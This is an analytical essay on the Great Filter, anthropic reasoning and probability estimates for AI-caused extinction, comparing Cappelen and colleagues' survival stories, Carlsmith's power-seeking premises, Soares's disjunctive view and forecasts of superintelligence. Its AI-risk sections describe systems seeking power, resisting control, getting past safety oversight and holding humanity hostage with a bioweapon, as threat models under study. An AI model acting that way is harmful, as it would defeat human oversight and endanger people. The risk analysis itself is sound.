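Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that evolution has hard steps, but only two, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and in living cells the code also specifies that machinery, so the two have to develop together. They conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck. Our ancestors passed through both, so the conjecture favors the view that life like ours is rare. Finding Martian microbes with a genetic code that arose independently would be evidence that the code is not a bottleneck,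 but would leave the case for language unchanged.

The strongest recent evidence for an easy step concerns the origin of life. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) compares the hypotheses that life starts quickly or slowly on Earth-like planets. His method allows for the possibility that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, so that only planets where life started early have observers. For the dates he uses, the minimum odds in favor of a quick start are the lifespan of the biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. With a lifespan of 5.3 billion years, the minimum odds are about 13 to 1.

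If the first row of the Mars table were entirely about the chemistry of life's origin, evidence of this strength would raise the credence that a filter lies ahead from 20% to about 32%, almost as much as finding Martian microbes would. Kipping advises caution because the new date may not survive scrutiny and Earth-like conditions may be rare.

### What our own existence shows

The fact that life arose on Earth does not show that life is common. Bostrom points out that observers find themselves only on planets where intelligent life evolved, the same selection effect that weakened Chalmers's evolutionary argument.

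Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, make this precise. If there are N suitable sites and each has a probability q of producing observers, our existence supports a hypothesis in proportion to the probability that observers arise somewhere:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With a million sites, this probability is almost 1 whether q is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so our existence doesn't help us choose between them. If q is one in a billion, the probability is only 0.001, and our existence is strong evidence against that hypothesis. Brewer and colleagues find that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out rarity either. If life appeared after half a billion years on a planet that stays habitable for 10 billion, then by their formula this early start favors the best-fitting rate over a very low one by a factor of only about seven, as long as the low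 rate still makes life likely somewhere. That factor is worth including, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' model.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this kind of reasoning. It treats life on Earth as "old evidence" and says we should judge its probability as if life had not yet begun here. The Earth would then be a typical young planet, and the appearance of life on it would be strong evidence that life starts easily. But nobody chose the Earth before knowing that it had life, because we ask about this planet rather than a sterile one only as a result of living here.

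The selection effect would be much more worrying under full non-indexical conditioning, a rule Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Under this rule, a person's evidence is that someone with exactly their memories exists somewhere. This is more probable in a universe with more observers, so the rule favors abundant life. In one calculation by Brewer and colleagues, a person who follows it becomes 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. Combined with the silence, that confidence would make it more likely that the filter is a later step, possibly one ahead of us. Brewer and colleagues regard the 99.9% confidence as a reason to reject the rule, because a person could reach it without any astronomy. But a reader who accepts the rule would have to redo Sandberg and colleagues' calculation before taking reassurance from it.

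### Surviving without being seen

The choice between rare life and a short future leaves out civilizations that last a long time without spreading visibly. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so only civilizations that stop expanding would survive. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers limits on technology that would leave other civilizations with little ability to signal and little motive to explore. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that civilizations might expand in ways that are hard to detect.

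Hanson and Bostrom reply that one expanding civilization would be enough to fill the galaxy. If 99.9% of a million civilizations stayed at home, a thousand others could still expand, and a civilization that stayed at home for fifty thousand years might then start expanding. Expansion doesn't require rapid growth either. If the number of settled star systems started at one and doubled only once every million years, it would pass 100 billion within 37 million years.

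This reply is strong against explanations that depend on choice, because they require nearly every civilization to make the same choice, as does the abstention disjunct of the simulation argument. It is weaker against physical limits, because if travel between stars is impossible in practice, it is impossible for everyone, whatever they choose. Hanson mentioned this possibility and noted that humanity would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

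What we have failed to see also matters. Radio signals like those humanity typically emits would be detectable from only about 60 light years away, and Mills and colleagues report that most researchers who search for signals are not puzzled by their lack of success, because they have searched so little. The absence of large-scale engineering is better evidence. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization uses more than 85% of the starlight, though this excludes only very conspicuous civilizations.

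Adding this possibility changes what we can conclude about extinction from the Mars example. The bottom row of the table covers every way civilizations at our stage might fail to become visible. If we divide that row's credence equally between nearly all such civilizations destroying themselves and nearly all surviving unseen, finding microbes on Mars raises our credence in each from 10% to about 17%.

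## Extinction caused by AI: one chain of premises or many ways to survive

Extinction caused by a superintelligence is on Bostrom's list of possible filters, but it does not count as extinction before superintelligence. Arguments about extinction caused by AI are still relevant because their critics disagree about how to chain premises together. Some authors list the steps that lead to disaster and others list the steps that lead to survival, and their estimates of the probability of disaster range from under 3% to over 90%.

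### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival, and the period in question is a few thousand years. "Destroy" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The probability that AI causes extinction therefore cannot be higher than the probabilities of destruction that Cappelen and colleagues calculate, and may be lower.

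Humanity survives the threat from AI if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail and call the four results survival stories.

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. One objection is that AI systems may improve AI systems, as Good and Chalmers argued. Another is that AI may not need superintelligence to destroy humanity. Millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be enough, and extinction would then come before superintelligence. Defenders of a plateau answer that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may slow progress for decades but hardly for millennia. AI's recent progress at research tasks makes an early plateau even less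 likely.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. A ban could apply to systems above a certain level, to machine learning as a whole, or even to programming languages, and governments could enforce it by monitoring the special chips that large models need. But people do not agree that AI threatens their survival, the rewards for building it are large, and a developer that stops cannot make its rivals stop. An accident might change this, but the small accidents that are likely may persuade nobody, and one large enough to persuade everyone is much less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but car accidents kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. No ban that followed an accident has yet lasted close to a thousand years.

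In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. The AI doesn't have to be benevolent; it could care only about obscure mathematics, or leave to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles to this outcome. Companies want AI workers to help them beat competitors, so developers will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Almost any goal requires resources that people also want, and a system may resist people's attempts to control it. If a system simply left the Earth, its developers would build another that stayed. Today's main training methods also give little assurance about what a much more capable system would do.

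The remaining story is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that plans to destroy them. Every safety tool has a weak point. For example, a human supervisor can miss something, and a shutdown switch can fail. Even small risks of failure add up over thousands of years. AI could help improve safety, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind whenever systems gain a new ability. They also expect developers who have made a system safe to use the safety margin to build a more powerful one.

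Success in one survival story can make another less likely, as when better oversight prevents an accident that might have led to a ban on AI research. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

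### From survival stories to a probability of doom

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Each coin's probability is conditional on all the earlier coins having landed tails.

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who has more faith in alignment than in the other stories. The table shows this person's estimates for the four steps.

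| Survival story | Chance of success if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures it saves | Share of futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 18% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 14.4% | 21.6% |

The probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

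Other estimates lead to very different results. Someone who gives each story a 10% chance gets a probability of doom of about 66%. At 50% for each story it is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. The pessimist's probability of doom is thus 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their probabilities of survival differ by less than a factor of three. (The article mistakenly applies the larger factor to survival. It also says that chances between 5% and 25% lead to a probability of doom between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.)

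Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of doom is at least 5%, and that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight more than 75% to keep doom below 5%. This is a good challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without saying how humanity will survive. But the 5% figure is less secure than it looks, because someone who gives each of the four stories a 60% chance, which is hardly extreme confidence, gets a probability of doom of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The obstacles to each story are reasons to doubt it, but they do not show whether its chance is 40% or 60%.

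The first premise could also fail in a way the four stories omit, if something else destroys humanity before AI becomes extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention this complication and leave it to the reader. Suppose a reader gives such an extinction a 10% probability and applies the alignment fan's estimates to the remaining 90%. The probability that AI destroys humanity falls from 21.6% to 19.4%, but the probability that humanity survives also falls, from 78.4% to 70.6%.

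### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had earlier divided the path to disaster into six premises. His report concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is a drastic loss in how good humanity's future can be, so it can occur without extinction.

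The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own figures for the same premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each figure in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that would | 40% | 75% |
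| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

None of Lifland's figures is more than twice Carlsmith's, but the final result is six times as high. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six original figures in the report.

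Some of those figures now look out of date. Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because planning might not be useful for many tasks. Companies have since launched coding agents, so this doubt is much weaker. If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their original figures, the result is about 10%.

Carlsmith also pointed out that his estimate is a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

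To test whether the number of premises had affected his answer, he condensed the argument to three: such systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises had not biased him, because he was trying to be consistent and, as he admitted, had become used to thinking in six premises.

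Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought that was probably too low. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from Soares's views about AI, not from the form of the argument. For instance, Soares thinks a system could work out by reasoning alone how to build machines that kill everyone, while Carlsmith is less sure it could gain such an advantage so easily.

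### Many ways to fail

In 2022 Soares argued that AI disaster is disjunctive, because many different failures lead to it, while survival requires a long series of successes. He was objecting to the idea that disaster is a narrow target that AI would have to hit. He sorted the necessary successes into three groups. The state of the world has to allow a cautious group time to build safe AI and use it to prevent disaster. Researchers have to solve the technical problems of alignment before those problems become fatal. The organization that builds the AI has to recognize real solutions, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. Soares put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

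He anticipated the objection that he was multiplying the probabilities of events that are not independent. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He agreed, and concluded that listing more problems cannot push the probability of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity proves competent, in which case it succeeds in each group with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it succeeds in each with a probability of 0.1. The overall chance of success in any one group is then 0.26, and someone who multiplied 0.26 three times would put survival at 1.8%. The correct figure is

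0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.147

Survival is therefore about eight times as likely as the simple multiplication suggests, though disaster still has a probability of 85%.

Any argument that disaster requires several premises to be true can be restated as a list of ways to survive. If disaster requires all six of Carlsmith's premises, a single false premise is enough for survival along that path. Carlsmith wrote such a version himself, in which humanity avoids this kind of disaster if any one of six things goes right, and it gave the same 95% chance of avoiding it. The form of an argument therefore cannot settle whether disaster is likely. Soares and Cappelen and colleagues disagree about whether one success is enough.

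In the survival stories, one success is enough by definition, but that success may require many others. Alignment, for example, has to work for everyone who builds extremely powerful AI. If twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of aligning their systems, the chance that all twenty succeed is only 36%. Lifland makes a related criticism of Carlsmith's premises. He thinks they lead readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, when readers should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that does. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, including risks unrelated to AI.

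The number of developers matters less if aligned systems could contain a dangerous one, because humanity could then survive several failures. But if attack is much easier than defense, one failure might be fatal. Max Harms, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility that a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if nearly all others were aligned. Anyone estimating the chance of alignment therefore has to specify how many systems must be aligned, and for how long.

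### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a conditional probability that is too low, and multiplying them. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, takes its main example from an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall.

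By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, since a surprising event can occur even if no one made a mistake. The error was in the figures for the later stages. If Silver had used 75% for the last two together, his original estimate would have been 4.7%, three times the product of his six figures.

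Arbital gives several reasons for this error. People may forget to suppose that the earlier stages succeeded. Even if they remember, it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned from those successes. For example, a candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably stronger than his critics thought. People also tend to choose middling probabilities because high ones sound overconfident, and a skeptic may be tempted to list extra stages. An event also may not need every stage on the list. Trump won enough delegates before the party convention, so he did not have to win a fight there.

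Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method. The blogger jefftk (2016), whose estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work had been criticized by Yudkowsky, disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Jefftk says that each of his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, he thought that simulating his brain was unlikely to be too expensive, since a civilization that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He adds that businesses often estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

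That defense is convincing, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if they are the right ones. But the businesses can measure each rate by observing many customers, while nobody can measure how often powerful AI disempowers humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimate may therefore suffer from the error even though he stated every probability conditionally. Still, the two premises at 40% lower his result the most, and a critic has to argue that those figures are too low, not just that the argument has six premises.

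### The opposite error

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, gives a name to the corresponding way of making an event look likely. An author lists many routes to an event, gives each a probability that is slightly too high, and combines them. Ten independent routes with a probability of 10% each lead to the event with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If each of the ten routes really has a probability of 3%, the correct total is about 26%. That figure assumes the routes are independent, which matters just as much. They might instead all depend on the same unlikely discovery, and any of them would follow from it. If that discovery has a probability of 10%, then each route does too, and the total is also 10%, whereas adding the ten probabilities would give 100%.

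In his first cryonics estimate, jefftk made an error of this kind by including so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He also gives an example of how estimates for overlapping routes can be inconsistent. Someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China is consistent only if any war would involve both countries.

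A long list of dates can have the same effect as a long list of routes. Harms imagines someone who knows little about the year 2093 and guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in that year. Making the same guess for every year of a century implies a 63% chance of extinction. Each guess sounds modest, so the person can arrive at this figure without ever having decided that extinction was likely.

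This affects the claim by Cappelen and colleagues that small risks will eventually defeat oversight. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and stays the same for a thousand years. The chance of survival is the average of the chances under the two rates, or about 45%. Applying the average yearly risk of about 0.5% to every year would give only about 0.6%. That is too low because survival for a few centuries would be strong evidence that the risk was the lower one, so the risk in later years, given survival until then, is much less than 0.5%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that developers will keep building more powerful systems, so a safe record with old systems is weak evidence about new ones. That is a good reason to expect the risk to keep returning, but it depends on what developers do and not just on how much time passes.

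### Checking an estimate for both errors

Suppose a cautious reader assigns 70% to any uncertain step in an argument. If an author lists six steps that must all happen for disaster, the reader's probability of disaster is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If another author lists six steps that must all happen for survival, the reader's probability of survival is about 12%, which makes disaster about 88% likely. These two estimates cannot both be right, even though the reader assigned 70% to every step.

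The way to find the mistake is to ask for the probability of each step given all the earlier ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose argument Harms criticizes, reached a probability of 2.6% for disaster from misaligned AI by listing five ways to avoid it:

- nobody builds AI that could seize power (10%);
- ordinary training aligns it (70%);
- other alignment methods work (70%);
- people shut it down after a warning (60%);
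- it is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

He stated that each figure supposes the earlier ways have failed. Harms doubts that he allowed enough for what those failures would reveal.

The two alignment figures show how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, ordinary training and other methods each have a 95% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each then has about a 70% chance, as in the list. But out of 100 equally likely worlds, ordinary training fails in 3.5 of the 70 easy ones and 27 of the 30 hard ones. So if ordinary training fails, there is about an 89% chance that alignment is hard, and only about a 20% chance that other methods work. Correcting for this raises the probability of disaster from 2.6% to about 7%.

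The same check can lower the estimated chance of disaster. In the example based on Soares's argument, success on one group of problems was evidence of competence, and accounting for this raised the estimated chance of survival from 1.8% to 14.7%.

When an author lists routes instead of steps, each future should be counted only once. The alignment fan's four chances of success add up to 120%, but each applies only to the futures that the earlier stories have not already covered. Humanity therefore survives through one of these stories in 78.4% of all futures. Routes to disaster can overlap too. Harms points out that the five-step estimate leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI, and Bentham's Bulldog separately gives these an 8% chance. With the corrected 7% for misalignment, the combined chance of disaster is 15% only if no future contains both kinds. If every future with a misalignment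 disaster also contained a misuse disaster, the total would be 8%.

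## Estimating the chance of extinction before superintelligence

The probability of extinction before superintelligence excludes extinction caused by a superintelligence. It depends on how dangerous everything else is, including AI short of superintelligence, and on how many years humanity faces those dangers before superintelligence arrives.

### What our survival so far implies

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the easiest to assess, because humanity has faced them throughout its history. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers a limit on the total natural risk from how long humans have survived. Adding up the known hazards would be less reliable, since there may be others nobody has discovered.

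If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so our survival is strong evidence against a rate that high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible rate with a rate of one in 100 million a year, which is so low that survival until now was almost certain. The table shows the yearly rates at which our survival would have been a tenth or a millionth as likely as at that low rate.

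| Record of survival | Years | A tenth as likely | A millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the most cautious limit, one in 14,000 a year, implies at most a 0.7% chance of natural extinction over the next century. At one in 870,000, the chance would be about 0.01%. These limits come from likelihoods, so a reader's final credence also depends on their prior. Someone who was initially a million times more confident in a rate of one in 14,000 than in the very low rate would now find the two equally credible, but that prior is hard to justify.

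A species can study its own record only if it survives long enough to develop science, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with several models. In the simplest, a species has a constant chance each year of becoming able to study its past. The limits for *Homo sapiens* then rise by less than a factor of two, however small that chance is, because if extinction were usually quick, the few species that developed science in time would have done so early. For example, if extinction took 1,000 years on average and science took a million, the lucky species would develop science after only about 1,000 years, when their record was 1/200 as long as ours.

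We could infer nothing about extinction risk from our record if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to ask the question would have survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa dates from as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so its timing varied a great deal. The limits also fit data that this bias affects less. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is equivalent to a yearly extinction risk of about one in 560,000 per species, and asteroids at least 5 kilometers wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

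The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which they never faced. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies a risk of at least one in 3,000 that year, more than four times the most cautious natural limit. Some risks are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. For natural disease to carry a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

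### What forecasters expect

For the newer dangers, the main evidence is the judgment of people who have thought about them. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants explained their forecasts to each other and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the median forecasts below, where a catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

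| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts' median is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how often one would kill everyone. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median puts the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone at roughly 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains why extinction is so much harder to cause than catastrophe. It would require killing virtually everyone across the many environments people live in, leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcoming humanity's attempts to respond.

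Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea of extinction. The superforecasters had proved their skill on short-term questions, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. How a question is asked can also affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of roughly a million. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less prone to this effect, but did not know by how much.

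Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, according to the institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. These questions concern short-term developments such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

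There is more evidence about the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters' doubts about the arrival of superintelligence therefore deserve less weight than their general record would suggest.

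The tournament asked about extinction by 2100 from any cause, including superintelligence, so a forecaster's total is an upper limit on their probability that extinction happens by 2100 and before superintelligence. Including superintelligence matters because AI was the largest single danger in the superforecasters' forecasts, with a median of 0.38%, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the experts' 6% is about 0.08% a year and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.013% a year.

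### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, developed by Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, aims to show that such estimates are too low, whatever the particular dangers are. Suppose that a reader considers only two possibilities, and gives a 5% credence to there being 200 billion people in total and 95% to there being 200 trillion. The reader then takes into account their birth rank, which is their place in the order of all human births. It is near 100 billion, since about that many people have been born so far.

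If people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live, as the argument assumes, the chance of having any particular rank up to 200 billion is one in 200 billion if that is the total, and one in 200 trillion if the total is 200 trillion. The rank is therefore a thousand times more likely on the smaller total, and the credence in that total becomes

(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98

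A reader who thought humanity would probably have a vast future is now 98% confident that half of all people have already been born.

One reply adds the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. If the larger total is a thousand times the smaller, it gets a thousand times as much support, and the credence in the smaller total falls from 5% to about 0.005%. Taking the person's birth rank into account then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand, which returns the credence to exactly 5%. The two adjustments cancel for any pair of totals.

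The self-indication assumption also has odd consequences. Bostrom imagined physicists with two equally supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the assumption could tell them, without any experiment, that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. And although the assumption counters the doomsday argument, it gives another reason for pessimism because, like full non-indexical conditioning, it makes it more likely that the Great Filter lies ahead.

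A reader can also reject the doomsday argument's first step. People who know roughly when they were born have no obvious reason to treat themselves as if they might have been born at any time in history. Bostrom's simulation argument does not need this assumption, because its indifference principle covers only positions that people cannot distinguish using their evidence. A simulated and an unsimulated person can both believe that their birth rank is 100 billion, and neither can tell which of the two they are. The doomsday argument requires people to count themselves among others whose birth ranks they know differ from their own. A reader can therefore accept the simulation argument while rejecting both the doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption.

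Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument learns little from it about the chance of extinction before superintelligence. If the smaller total is correct, 100 billion people have yet to be born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take some 770 years, which leaves plenty of time to build superintelligence. The total could also stay small without anyone dying early if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as people in the sense the argument requires.

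### Two yearly rates

To estimate which event comes first, let h be the yearly rate of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, and let s be the yearly rate at which humanity achieves superintelligence. If both rates are constant and the events are independent, then

P(extinction first) = h / (h + s)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that a species develops science before it dies out. The formula works because the odds that extinction comes before superintelligence are h to s, no matter when the first of the two happens. If h is 0.001 and s is 0.2, superintelligence is 200 times as likely as extinction to come first, so the chance that extinction comes first is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. If s is only 0.01, superintelligence is ten times as likely, and the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The average wait for superintelligence, if nothing interrupts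 it, is five years in the first case and a hundred in the second.

| Source of h | h per year | Extinction first if s = 0.01 | Extinction first if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious natural limit | 0.00007 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.00013 | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| Experts' median | 0.0008 | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| Illustrative round number | 0.001 | 9.1% | 0.5% |

The speed of AI progress matters more here than the choice between experts and superforecasters. Raising s from 0.01 to 0.2 makes it almost twenty times less likely that extinction comes first, while replacing the experts' median with the superforecasters' makes it about six times less likely. If superintelligence is probably a few years away, extinction is very unlikely to come first, even on the experts' figure. It is also very unlikely to come first for someone who accepts the doomsday argument and expects humanity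 to last another 770 years on average. Their h is about 0.0013, which gives a 0.6% chance that extinction comes first when s is 0.2.

Nobody knows s, however, and using its average gives the wrong answer. Suppose that h is 0.001 and that s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.002. The chance that extinction comes first is 0.5% at the high rate and 33% at the low one, for an average of about 17%. Using the average rate of 0.101 would give only 1%.

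If superintelligence is impossible, s is zero, and extinction is eventually certain for any constant h above zero. A reader who gives this possibility 10% must therefore put the chance that extinction comes first at 10% or more, even if h is 0.001 and extinction is on average a thousand years away. A time limit avoids this. If the estimate covers only the next century, the same 10% adds only about one percentage point to the chance of extinction coming first when h is 0.001.

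### Current forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasters have recently moved their dates much closer. Much of the change stems from a November 5, 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

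Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew out the consequences in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They consider two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Every member of the team now thinks the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. Previously, the member who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give the second milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

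They reached these figures by several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas are worth trying, puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in summer or early autumn 2027. Extrapolating what researchers say about how much AI increases their output gives mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to the scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the METR report, even the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026, which also suggests something in the model was wrong.

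Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

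The evidence behind these changes has gaps. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report because it might have helped competitors. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts depend too much on tasks that a computer can grade. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

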